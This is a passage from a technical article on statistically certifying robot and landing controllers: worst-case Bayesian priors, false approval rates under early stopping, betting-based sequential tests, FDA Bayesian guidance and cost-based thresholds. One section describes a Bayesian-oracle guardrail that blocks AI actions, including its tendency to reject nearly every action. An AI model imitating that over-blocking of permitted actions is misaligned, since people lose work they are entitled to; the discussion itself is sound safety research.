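The same thing happens with rollouts. For ε = 0.01, b = 0.05 and θ = 0.9, a test with no failures takes 19 rollouts whatever ℓ is. A test with one failure depends heavily on it:

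| Smallest possible failure probability, ℓ | Rollouts needed, one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.0001 | 137 |
| 0.000001 | 227 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Under the worst prior in the last row, a good controller never fails, so one failure shows that the controller is not good. A tester therefore has to justify ℓ as carefully as θ.

For Jiang and Yang's SAC-2M, with 99 successes in 100 rollouts, the lowest q is 0.96 when θ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.001, about the same as under the uniform prior. Lowering θ alone to 0.5, or ℓ alone to 0.0001, reduces it to 0.74. For PPO-10M, with 96 successes, the lowest q is about 0.0002 when θ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.001, compared with 0.57 under the uniform prior.

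That tiny value does not justify rejecting PPO-10M, because the engineer's belief also fits a prior that puts all of the remaining 10% between 0.01 and 0.05. Under that prior, q is 1 whatever the results. The lowest q can justify approval, but rejecting a controller requires the highest q to be low. Researchers in robust Bayesian analysis, a closely related field, calculate both limits and use the gap between them to measure how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Here the gap is close to its maximum of 1.

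### Each claim has its own worst prior

The worst prior depends on which quantity the assessor wants to bound, so Zhao and colleagues warn against finding it once and using it for every calculation. A prior that is worst for one quantity gives results that are too optimistic for another.

Suppose an engineer with ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.9 first asks how likely the next run is to fail. After two successes, the prior that maximises this chance puts 90% of its probability at x = 0.01 and 10% at x = 0.35. Putting the 10% just above x = 0.05 instead would give a lower chance of failure, because failures are much rarer at that value.

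If the engineer then reuses this prior to calculate the approval probability for b = 0.05, the result is 0.954, enough for approval after two rollouts. The correct worst prior for that question puts the 10% just above 0.05, which two successes do little to rule out, and gives 0.907. It takes 19 successes to reach 0.95. The reused prior gives too high a probability because a controller that fails 35% of the time is much easier to rule out than one that fails 5% of the time.

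### Test logs that omit the type of failure

A calculation can also be too optimistic because the test log leaves something out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some logs record which of these happened, and others record only that the monitor failed.

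The two kinds of log give the same result if nothing has failed, but their results can differ greatly after one failure. In Salako and Muhammad's main example, the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in ten billion decisions, and assumes that neither type of error has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records the type of error, the assessor needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as when the type is missing.

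Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a landing controller fails at most 1% of the time, but knows nothing about how it fails. A good controller might sometimes miss the pad but never crash. If so, a single crash proves that the controller is not a good one, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. If the log records only "failure", the engineer cannot take this into account. With ℓ = 0.001, the calculation would allow approval after 94 rollouts.

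Setting a separate lower limit on the probability of each type of failure makes recovery possible. If missing the pad and crashing each have a probability of at least 0.0001, a test with one recorded crash needs 170 rollouts for approval, compared with 124 under the same beliefs when the type of failure isn't recorded.

When the types of the failures are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the lowest confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and using the smallest result. This is safe but can be severe. With only an overall lower limit on the failure probability, the resulting confidence is zero after any failure.

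Salako and Muhammad use the same reasoning to answer Popov (2026), whose *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* objects to assessments that describe a car by a single failure probability. By their account, Popov compared a conservative calculation of this kind with a Bayesian model that separates the car's operating modes, and the conservative calculation was not always the more cautious one. They accept this result but reply that the method guarantees the lowest value only for a given statistical model and given data, and that it would have been conservative in Popov's comparison too if it had included the modes. Their reply defends the mathematics, but the tester must still work out which details the model should include.

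### Choosing a cautious hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that checks each action of an AI system before it happens and blocks the action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail starts with a complete prior over a set of theories about the world and updates it with data. It then uses the highest prediction of harm from any theory that is still plausible, rather than the average across theories.

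To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three equally likely theories, under which a controller fails in 1%, 5% or 20% of runs. After 20 successes, their posterior probabilities are about 69%, 30% and 1%, and the average predicted failure probability is 2.4%. With α = 0.01, the 20% theory is narrowly excluded and the cautious estimate is 5%. With α = 0.005, it is kept and the estimate is 20%.

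Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate stays at or above the true probability of harm throughout the sequence of observations. The data do not have to be independent. In the three-theory example, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.017, so both values of α qualify.

Conservative Bayesian inference considers many priors and finds the lowest approval probability that any of them gives. Bengio and colleagues keep one prior and look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the data. They therefore still need a complete prior that gives the true theory some probability. The lower that probability is, the smaller α has to be, and a smaller α rules out fewer alarming theories.

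Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which any reward above a set threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so by their condition a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averaged the theories' predictions. The first open question they list is how to limit excessive caution.

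### Where the prior confidence comes from

Conservative Bayesian inference protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it takes θ as given. If θ is too high, the result is too optimistic. An engineer who claims to be 95% sure that x is at most 0.01 needs no rollouts to approve a controller at b = 0.05, because the odds are already 19 to 1. Even at θ = 0.9, the 19 successes only raise the odds from 9 to 19. A controller that fails 10% of the time has about a 14% chance of producing 19 successes in a row.

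Zhao and colleagues would estimate θ from the record of similar systems by taking the fraction that later proved free of safety faults and reducing it to allow for doubts about the data. Salako and Muhammad add formal methods for questioning experts, who might review the test reports and the development process and then say how much various failures would surprise them. Salako and Muhammad do not expect this to produce a single correct value, and they advise repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

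For a newly trained neural network, the historical record may be short or poor. Only one of the twelve landing controllers in Jiang and Yang's study had an observed success rate of at least 99%. A tester who set θ = 1/12 based on that record would need 130 failure-free rollouts, more than the 100 that Jiang and Yang's rule allows.

Zhao and colleagues place more hope in safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning, such as one that stops the car safely. Engineers can check these with conventional methods, and high confidence in the subsystem could support a high θ for the whole vehicle. This helps only if the backup can handle the main controller's failures. A car can often stop safely at the roadside, but a rocket a few metres above the pad cannot simply stop where it is.

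### Are the worst priors too pessimistic?

No engineer believes that a controller fails either exactly 1% or just over 5% of the time, with nothing in between. The worst prior also changes with the results. For the engineer with θ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.001, the lowest q is 0.95 after 19 successes and drops to 0.32 if the next rollout fails. An ordinary Bayesian who had started with the same two points, at 0.01 and 0.05, would drop only to 0.80. The rest of the drop happens because the method switches to a different prior after the failure.

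Salako and Muhammad agree that nobody could choose to be this sceptical in advance, since the worst prior depends on what happens in the test. They argue that an assessor could still have held that prior without contradicting any of the stated evidence, and that the resulting doubts would then have been justified. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* similarly defends a result of zero against the objection that it is too harsh, on the grounds that the evidence was too weak to exclude the unfavourable possibility.

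This reply is convincing if the assessor has stated everything the evidence supports. But an engineer who finds the worst prior absurd probably knows something that the single statement about ε left out, and leaving it out can greatly increase the testing required. In the same paper, for example, the required testing increases roughly tenfold when the worst prior has to agree with a uniform prior about only two failure probabilities, such as one in a million and one in 10,000.

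As the partial description of the prior becomes more detailed, the lowest value approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. For a controller with b = 0.05, the complete uniform prior requires 58 rollouts. If the engineer accepts only that x has a 1% chance of being at most 0.01, the number rises to 183. If the engineer accepts the uniform prior's probability for every interval of width 0.01, but not how that probability is spread within each interval, the number is 72. This removes most of the extra testing without requiring a smooth curve for the prior, but the engineer has to justify 100 separate probabilities.

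## Limiting false approvals when testing can stop early

Conservative Bayesian inference still relies on θ, the tester's confidence in the controller before the test. A buyer or regulator who does not share that confidence may instead want a guarantee that the procedure will rarely approve any controller whose success probability p is below the requirement p₀, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

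The false approval rate is the share of tests that would end in approval if testers repeated the whole procedure many times on a controller with some fixed p below the required p₀. This definition does not use a prior. A common limit is 5%. Under the rules discussed here, better controllers are more likely to pass, so the rate is highest just below p₀, and testers only need to calculate it at p₀.

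### Fixing the number of rollouts in advance

The simplest procedure of this kind is a binomial test. The tester chooses the number of rollouts and the largest acceptable number of failures, then runs every rollout before deciding. If p is exactly 0.95, the controller completes n rollouts without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, one more rollout than the posterior rule needs with a uniform prior. If the plan allows one failure, the binomial test needs 93 rollouts, again one more than the posterior rule.

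This close agreement is specific to the uniform prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, q reaches 0.95 after 38 successes in a row, and a controller just below the requirement has about a 14% chance of achieving that.

The tester also has to stick to the plan. Suppose a controller fails once in a planned 59 rollouts, and the tester adds 34 more to try to meet the 93-rollout standard. Each test alone has a false approval rate below 5%. But a controller just below the requirement now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of approval to 7.5%.

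The same test can be stated as a lower confidence bound on p. The standard version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which a record at least as good as the observed one has a 5% chance. The tester approves the controller if the bound is at least p₀. The bound is 0.9505 after 59 successes in 59 rollouts, 0.953 after 99 in 100 (Jiang and Yang's SAC-2M), and 0.911 after 96 in 100 (their PPO-10M). In at least 95% of tests, the bound lies at or below the true p. This is a rate over many tests, not the probability that SAC-2M meets the requirement.

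The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly conservative because the number of successes must be a whole number. Vincent and colleagues use a less common bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This bound has exactly the stated confidence, and its average shortfall below the true success probability p is as small as possible. Users choose a confidence level and a maximum average shortfall, and the method finds the smallest number of rollouts that meets both.

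The disadvantage of the randomised bound is that identical records can lead to different decisions. After 50 successes in 50 rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.942, which is too low for approval at 0.95. The randomised bound reaches 0.95 about 65% of the time, so a developer whose controller was rejected could reasonably object that the decision depended on a random number.

### How repeated looks raise the false approval rate

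Vincent and colleagues warn testers not to keep running rollouts until enough of them succeed, because their bounds assume a fixed number. Jiang and Yang's rule does look at the results after every rollout from 30 to 100. Since it can approve a controller only at rollout 58 with no failures, or at rollout 92 with one failure among the first 58, the chance of approval is

p⁵⁸ + 58(1 − p)p⁹¹.

At p = 0.95, the chance of approval is 7.8%, even though the rule never approves a controller with q below 0.95. If the tester looked only once, after 100 rollouts, the same threshold would allow at most one failure, and the chance of approval would be 3.7%.

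The maximum of 100 rollouts keeps the increase small. Without a maximum or a rejection threshold, the rule would be certain to approve a controller with p exactly 0.95 eventually, because chance variation in the results would carry q past any threshold below 1 (by the law of the iterated logarithm). For a controller slightly below the requirement, the chance of approval would approach 1 as the shortfall approached zero.

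One remedy is to plan the looks and share the permitted 5% among them. For example, the tester could approve a controller after 70 successes in a row, or after 100 rollouts with exactly one failure. The chance of approval would then be p⁷⁰ + 70(1 − p)p⁹⁹, which is 4.9% at p = 0.95. The table compares the three rules:

| Success probability, p | Jiang and Yang's rule | One look, at rollout 100 | Looks at 70 and 100 |
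|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0.94 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.97 | 28% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 49% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 74% | 75% |

Each column is an approval curve, which statisticians call an operating characteristic. The two-look rule keeps the false approval rate under 5% and still approves a controller with p = 0.99 nearly as often as Jiang and Yang's rule does. All three rules approve a controller with p = 0.98 less than half the time, because 100 rollouts are too few to distinguish it reliably from one with p = 0.95.

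### Tests that stay valid at every look

A tester who does not know in advance when testing will end can divide the permitted error rate α among infinitely many looks. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), a study of robot testing, includes a test with a look after every run from the second onwards, using a significance level of α/(t(t + 1)) at run t. These levels add up to less than α, however long testing continues. But with the same levels, the binomial test would require 278 rollouts without a failure to approve a controller at 0.95, compared with 59 for a single look.

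A more efficient method treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on success before each rollout, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly p₀. After the rollout, the stake changes by a factor of

1 + ξ(x − p₀),

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ξ is the size of the bet, which the tester sets before seeing the result. If p equals p₀, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, and if p is lower, it shrinks. A stake that starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise a player who stopped on reaching 20 would come out ahead on average. The tester can therefore check the stake after every rollout, approve the controller if it reaches 20, and keep the false approval rate at or below 5% for every p below p₀.

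With p₀ = 0.95 and ξ = 0.84, each success multiplies the stake by about 1.042 and each failure divides it by five. A controller that never fails reaches 20 after 73 rollouts, and one that fails once needs 113. A controller with p = 0.99 is certain to pass eventually, after about 122 rollouts on average, but it has only a 48% chance of passing within the first 100, compared with 75% under the two-look rule. A tester with a firm limit on the number of rollouts does better to plan the test around it.

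*Beyond Binary Success* uses a similar bet to compare two robot controllers. The stake grows when the new controller scores higher than the old one and shrinks when it scores lower. The method uses earlier results to choose each bet. It fixes the limit on false positives and aims to minimise test length and missed improvements within that limit. On data from more than 4,500 hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones, it needed up to 70% fewer evaluations than standard fixed-size tests. Scores that gave partial credit for progress separated controllers faster than scores that recorded only success or failure.

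The same idea can produce a confidence bound that testers can check at any time. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines a confidence sequence as a series of sets, one after each observation, where the probability that any set ever misses the true value is at most γ. An ordinary 95% interval gives this kind of guarantee for only one sample size. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that testers can build such a sequence by running a sequential test for every possible value of p and keeping the values not yet rejected.

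*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines this approach with simulators to estimate the average performance of a fixed robot controller. Real runs are expensive, so the method uses simulated results to get more information from a small number of real ones.

### Is early stopping a problem for Bayesians?

Many Bayesians see no need for any of these corrections. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) finds that people mean different things when they say that Bayesian methods can handle early stopping. Some mean that the stopping rule does not change the posterior, which is true as long as the prior does not depend on the stopping rule. Others mean that posterior probabilities stay calibrated, so that the hypothesis is true in 90% of the tests that end with a posterior probability of 90%. A much stronger claim is that the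 error rate stays below a limit for every p.

Jiang and Yang's rule is calibrated if controllers' success probabilities follow its uniform prior. If 100,000 controllers were tested, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule would approve about 2,373 of them, of which about 116 would have a success probability below 0.95. These false approvals are 4.9% of all approvals, within the 5% that the approval threshold allows, even though the tester may look at the results up to 71 times.

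Suppose a lab submits nine controllers with p = 0.94 for every one with p = 0.99. The rule approves 4.0% of the weaker controllers and 79% of the better ones, so about 31% of its approvals are wrong. The tester would still report a deployment risk of at most 5% for each approval. The calculation of q is correct for the uniform prior, but that prior does not describe this lab's controllers.

De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, demonstrate this with simulations. They start from an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that compares the hypothesis that an average is zero with an alternative in which the average comes from a normal prior. Rouder simulated 20,000 datasets under each hypothesis and stopped each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among datasets that ended with the same posterior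 odds, the ratio of datasets generated under one hypothesis to those generated under the other was close to those odds. Rouder concluded that early stopping is not a problem for Bayesians.

De Heide and Grünwald then changed how the data were generated. In one example, a researcher tests whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, using a standard but very broad prior for the size of the effect. When they drew the effects from this prior, the odds were again calibrated, with or without early stopping. They then fixed the average height at 1.3 metres with the new fertiliser and 1 metre with the old, but still calculated the odds with the broad prior. The stated odds were slightly off with a fixed number of observations, and on average considerably higher than the true odds with early stopping.

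They conclude that early stopping makes the results more sensitive to the choice of prior. The landing rule behaves similarly. It has a 3.7% chance of approving a controller just below the requirement with one look, and a 7.8% chance with many.

De Heide and Grünwald exempt Bayesians who really believe their priors, and propose a bet to identify them. The Jeffreys prior for a coin's chance of heads puts about ten times as much probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believes this prior should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the chance of heads is in the extreme region and loses 100 cents if it is in the middle one. De Heide and Grünwald proposed this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most declined.

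A tester who believes the uniform prior should accept a similar bet on a new controller, one that pays $1 if the controller's p is below 0.95 and loses $18 if it is not, because the prior gives odds of 19 to 1 that p is below 0.95. An engineer who has just spent months improving the controller might well refuse that bet.

Another problem with the Jeffreys prior is that it depends on the testing plan. A tester who stops after a fixed number of failures should in principle replace Beta(0.5, 0.5) with a different prior, one whose total probability is infinite. Testers who keep Beta(0.5, 0.5) under every stopping rule can still calculate a posterior, but they lose the original justification for the prior.

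### Arguments over the worst case

Defenders of the posterior rule can reply that 7.8% is the worst case and applies to controllers that barely miss the requirement. Approving a controller with p = 0.949 is hardly more harmful than approving one with p = 0.95. Approving a controller with p = 0.90 is a more serious mistake, and Jiang and Yang's rule does so only 0.3% of the time.

They can also object that limits on the false approval rate make the decision depend on the tester's intentions. Suppose two testers each see 59 successes in 59 rollouts. One planned to stop there and approves the controller. The other planned the two-look test and must run 11 more, although both have the same evidence.

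A low false approval rate also does not ensure that most approvals are right. If nine in ten controllers have p just below 0.95 and the rest have p = 0.99, about 37% of the approvals under the two-look rule will be wrong. If every controller a lab submits is inadequate, every approval is wrong regardless of the false approval rate.

However, a limit that holds for every p protects people who had no say in choosing the prior. A developer who wants approval also has a reason to keep testing until it gets a lucky run of successes, and a regulator may not know how the developer decided when to stop.

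Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what is at stake. For exploratory work, they consider a posterior with a clear meaning under any stopping rule to be enough. For decisions about health or large sums of money, they expect most researchers to want error limits that hold in every case, because most would admit that they choose their priors partly for convenience. On this view, an engineer could freely monitor q during development, but should use a test with a limited false approval rate for the final decision.

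### A model-checking bound that holds only on average

Some Bayesian methods have an error limit that appears to settle the dispute. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) simulate a system repeatedly and calculate the Bayes factor for the claim that its success probability meets a requirement. They accept the claim when the factor exceeds a threshold T and reject it when the factor falls below 1/T. They prove that, for any prior, the probability of either kind of error is at most 1/T.

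Every record that leads to acceptance is more than T times as probable for an adequate system as for an inadequate one. For an adequate system, the probabilities of these records add up to at most 1, so the probability of accepting an inadequate system is below 1/T.

But "inadequate" covers many values of p, and the proof averages the probability of each record over all those values, weighted by the prior. The limit therefore applies to an inadequate system drawn at random from the prior, not to each one individually. Hendriksen and colleagues make the same point about Bayes factors in general and call this kind of guarantee "semi-frequentist". Zuliani and colleagues describe their error probabilities as Bayesian, but a reader could easily think the theorem limits the probability of false approval for each inadequate system.

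An individual controller's chance of false approval can be far above the average that the theorem limits. Suppose the requirement is 0.95, the prior is uniform and T = 20, so the limit is 5%. The Bayes factor passes 20 after 14 successes in a row, and a controller just below the requirement has a 49% chance of achieving that. The average stays below 5% because most inadequate controllers under a uniform prior are far worse and soon fail. Jiang and Yang's posterior rule is much stricter because it starts from odds of 19 to 1 against the controller, which a Bayes factor leaves out.

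Zuliani and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine. Three sensors failed at random, and each fault lasted one second. The controller could compensate for one failed sensor but shut the engine down if two or more failed at once. A run counted as a success if the fuel flow never stayed at zero for a full second within 100 seconds. With a uniform prior and T = 1,000, the results were:

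| Average seconds between faults, by sensor | Requirement 0.90 | Requirement 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | Rejected after 8 runs | Rejected after 2 |
| 10, 8, 9 | Rejected after 710 | Rejected after 8 |
| 20, 10, 20 | Accepted after 44 | Rejected after 1,626 |
| 30, 30, 30 | Accepted after 44 | Accepted after 239 |

All eight decisions agree with Zuliani and colleagues' separate estimates of the success probabilities. The longest test took just over an hour on a desktop computer, and nearly all of that time went to simulation.

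The stated error limit for these tests is 0.1%. Under the tests' formula, 44 and 239 are exactly the numbers of successes in a row needed to take the Bayes factor past 1,000, so the accepted systems had not failed once. But a system with a success probability just below 0.99 completes 239 runs without a failure about 9% of the time, which is roughly 90 times the stated limit.

Zuliani and colleagues also tried priors concentrated around the true success probability, which shortened most of the tests. One test fell from 710 runs to 255, and another from 239 to 201. They obtained these priors by first estimating the success probability of the same simulated system, so the comparison leaves out the runs used for that estimate.

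The limit would hold for every inadequate controller if the tester compared the adequate values of p with p₀ alone, rather than with an average over all inadequate values. The Bayes factor would then be a betting stake of the kind described earlier. With a uniform prior between 0.95 and 1, the new Bayes factor takes 88 successes in a row to reach 20, compared with 14 for the original.

An older approach, which Zuliani and colleagues attribute to Younes and Simmons, sets an indifference region around the requirement, where either decision is acceptable. This addresses the objection about near misses. If a tester accepts either decision for p between 0.94 and 0.96, Jiang and Yang's rule already keeps its false approval rate to about 4%.

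### Testing many checkpoints

Even if the chance of false approval is limited to 5% for each controller, the chance of at least one false approval grows with the number of controllers tested. If a developer applies Jiang and Yang's rule to ten checkpoints, each with p just below 0.95 and a 7.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.078)¹⁰, or about 56%. A developer who retrains and tries again after each rejection, up to 20 times, has about an 80% chance of getting an inadequate controller approved if retraining brings no improvement.

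The risk was much lower for Jiang and Yang's own twelve checkpoints because most were far below the requirement. If their true success probabilities matched the reported rates, ten were inadequate, and the chance of approving at least one of those ten was about 5%, nearly all of it from PPO-7M.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false approval rate by the number of controllers. To keep the overall chance of a false approval below 5% for ten checkpoints, each needs a test with a false approval rate of at most 0.5%, which takes 104 rollouts without a failure instead of 59. Choosing one checkpoint from preliminary results and running a single final test on it with fresh rollouts usually takes fewer rollouts in total. *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential testing to rank robot controllers, which could help with the choice, but even the top-ranked controller may not meet the requirement.

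A Bayesian who trusts the prior does not need this correction. If controllers come from the uniform prior, about 4.9% of approvals are wrong whether the developer tests ten controllers or 10,000, because testing more controllers increases wrong and correct approvals in the same proportion.

### How the FDA handles the dispute

Drug regulators face the same disagreement, since a company can also check a clinical trial repeatedly and stop when the results look good. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses it in a nonbinding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which it published on 12 January 2026 and opened for comments for 60 days.

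The draft expresses a typical Bayesian success criterion as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required posterior probability. This has the same form as an approval threshold on q. The FDA then describes three ways to choose the numbers:

- set c so that the long-run rate of false positives stays below a limit, typically 2.5%;
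- interpret the posterior probability directly, and decide whether the remaining chance that the drug does not work is small enough;
- weigh the benefits and risks, possibly with an explicit loss for each kind of mistake.

Whether to limit the false positive rate or interpret the posterior probability directly depends on the purpose of the trial and the origin of the prior. The FDA considers such limits suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, and potentially useful when the prior is uninformative. Direct interpretation requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. Jiang and Yang's rule combines early stopping with an uninformative prior, so by this reasoning the false approval rate would be the natural check.

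Raising the landing rule's approval threshold from 0.95 to 0.965 would work, lowering the highest false approval rate to 3.6%. However, one failure would then rule out approval within 100 rollouts, so a controller with p = 0.99 would pass only 52% of the time. The FDA's draft also allows a separate criterion for each look. Requiring a q of 0.973 until rollout 99 and 0.964 at rollout 100 gives the two-look rule above, which approves the same controller 75% of the time.

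The draft mentions sceptical priors as another way to prevent approvals based on early luck. The Beta(1, 2) prior requires 91 successes in a row, which lowers the highest false approval rate to 0.9%, but a controller with p = 0.99 would pass only 40% of the time.

Some critics object to the link to false positive rates. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) comments that starting with this method "does not sound encouraging". Ji reports a similar objection from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need posterior probabilities and that tying them to long-run error rates causes confusion. Ji adds that the effects of such calibration are unclear and may need more research. FDA staff also say in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that the usual error-rate criterion may not suit Bayesian trials, for example those that borrow information from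 earlier studies.

The term "false positive" causes some of the confusion because, according to the FDA's draft, it has different meanings in conventional and Bayesian analyses. For controllers, the conventional meaning corresponds to the false approval rate and the Bayesian meaning to the deployment risk.

If a company and the FDA agree to do without a limit on the conventional rate, the draft still calls for simulations of how often the trial would reach the right conclusion. These should draw the true effects from several plausible distributions, including pessimistic ones, not just the prior used in the analysis. For the landing rule, the lab with nine controllers at 0.94 for every one at 0.99 could serve as a pessimistic case. The tester would then know before the first rollout that 31% of approvals could be wrong.

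## Weighing the costs of wrong approvals, wrong rejections and more testing

A 0.95 approval threshold and a 5% limit on false approvals are both choices that probability theory alone does not determine. Under the fourth position, the tester estimates the cost of each possible mistake, weights it by its probability, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

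Suppose that approving an inadequate controller costs C_FA, rejecting an adequate one costs C_FR, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of approval is then (1 − q)C_FA and the expected cost of rejection is qC_FR. Approval is at least as good as rejection when (1 − q)C_FA ≤ qC_FR, which rearranges to

q ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

Jiang and Yang derive this rule in their study of factory processes. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

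| Cost of a false approval relative to a false rejection | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.95 implies that one false approval is as bad as 19 false rejections. Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of at least 20 for safety-critical parts, 5 to 10 for many consumer products and close to 1 for cosmetic features. In the landing study, they set the threshold at 0.95 without discussing costs and left false rejection to later work.

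If testing had to end with the reported values of q, the rule would approve SAC-2M as long as a false approval cost no more than about 27 times as much as a false rejection. For PPO-10M, the limit would be 1.34 times.

In the factory data, raising the ratio from 1 to 5, 20 and 50 reduced the number of approved dimensions from 396 to 374, 331 and 320. At a ratio of 50, Jiang and Yang estimate that the cost-based rule reduced expected cost by 83% for dimensions with roughly normal measurements and by 90% for the others. But they calculated these costs from the same failure probabilities that the rule uses to decide, so its expected cost could not have been higher than the plain threshold's.

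Their simulation counts every approval of a process exactly at the requirement as a mistake, although the paper defines such a process as adequate, which would make rejections the mistakes. For a ratio of 20, they report that the cost-based rule lowers the expected cost for this process from 8.05 to 0.53. These figures imply that the plain threshold rejects the process about 60% of the time and the cost-based rule about 97% of the time, so the cost-based rule would do worse here. A cost-based rule lowers the average cost over the processes that the tester considers plausible, but not necessarily the cost for each one.

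### What deployment risk leaves out

This formula assigns the same cost to every false approval. With a requirement of 0.95, controllers with p = 0.949 and p = 0.5 both count as inadequate, but over 1,000 missions the first would fail about 51 times and the second about 500.

Two other quantities take the size of the problem into account. The expected shortfall is the average amount by which p falls below the requirement, counting zero whenever p meets it:

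expected shortfall = E[max(0, p₀ − p) | data].

The expected number of failures in M missions is M times one minus the posterior mean.

Suppose that controller A has a p of either 0.99 or 0.94, controller B has a p of either 0.99 or 0.60, and the tester starts with even odds in both cases. A poor version of B would soon fail, so six successes in a row are as reassuring for B as 58 are for A:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
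|---|---|---|
| Record | 58 successes in 58 | 6 successes in 6 |
| Approval probability, q | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Expected shortfall | 0.0005 | 0.0165 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 missions | 12.4 | 28.4 |

A and B have the same deployment risk, but B's expected shortfall is 35 times A's. If rejecting either controller were as bad as 20 failures in service, a tester who planned 1,000 missions should approve A and reject B.

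Statisticians who design acceptance tests already use costs of this kind. In *Bayesian reliability acceptance sampling plans* (2024), the cost of accepting a batch depends on its failure rate, while rejection has a fixed cost. Testing adds a cost for each item and each unit of test time, minus the value of items that survive. If the cost of acceptance is proportional to the number of failures, the decision depends only on the posterior mean, and there is no need to set a required success probability.

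*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) describes a related rule for A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product on live users. The test stops once the expected loss from choosing the apparently better version is small enough. For a controller, the expected loss from approval would be the expected shortfall. The rule suits a company that has already paid for development and worries only about releasing something harmful.

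However, the rule offers little protection against approving versions that fall just short of being an improvement. If the new version has no effect at all, the rule with a flat prior picks it about half the time, because neither choice counts as a loss by this measure. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, the rule gave the lowest regret only when releasing a version with no effect carried almost no penalty.

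### The chance of a failure in service

Someone planning a series of missions may care less about whether p meets the requirement than about whether anything will go wrong. After n successes in n rollouts, the uniform prior gives a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

that the next m missions will all succeed. After 58 successes in 58 rollouts, q is 0.95 and the deployment risk is about 5%. The chance that the next mission fails is 1 in 60. But the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 missions is 1 − 59/159, or 63%.

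These figures are consistent because a controller with p exactly 0.95 meets the requirement but has a 99.4% chance of failing at least once in 100 missions. A tester with a uniform prior would need 1,899 successes in a row to be 95% sure of 100 missions without a failure.

The 1 in 60 is the posterior mean failure probability, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses as its estimate for components that either work or fail on demand. Treating this estimate as the known failure probability would overstate the chance of at least one failure in 100 missions, giving 81% instead of 63%. The expected number of failures is 1.67 in both cases, but when the failure probability is uncertain, more of those failures come from the possibility that the controller is poor and fails several times.

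The least favourable prior can also be applied to future missions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* derives the lowest probability of m further successes that fits an assessor's partial beliefs. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a controller fails at most 1% of the time, and then sees 58 successes. The chance of at least one failure in the next 100 missions could be as high as 65%, even though the approval probability for a 0.95 requirement is at least 0.99. That worst case puts the remaining 10% of the prior at a failure probability of about 2%, because a much worse controller would probably have failed during the test.

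### The value of another rollout

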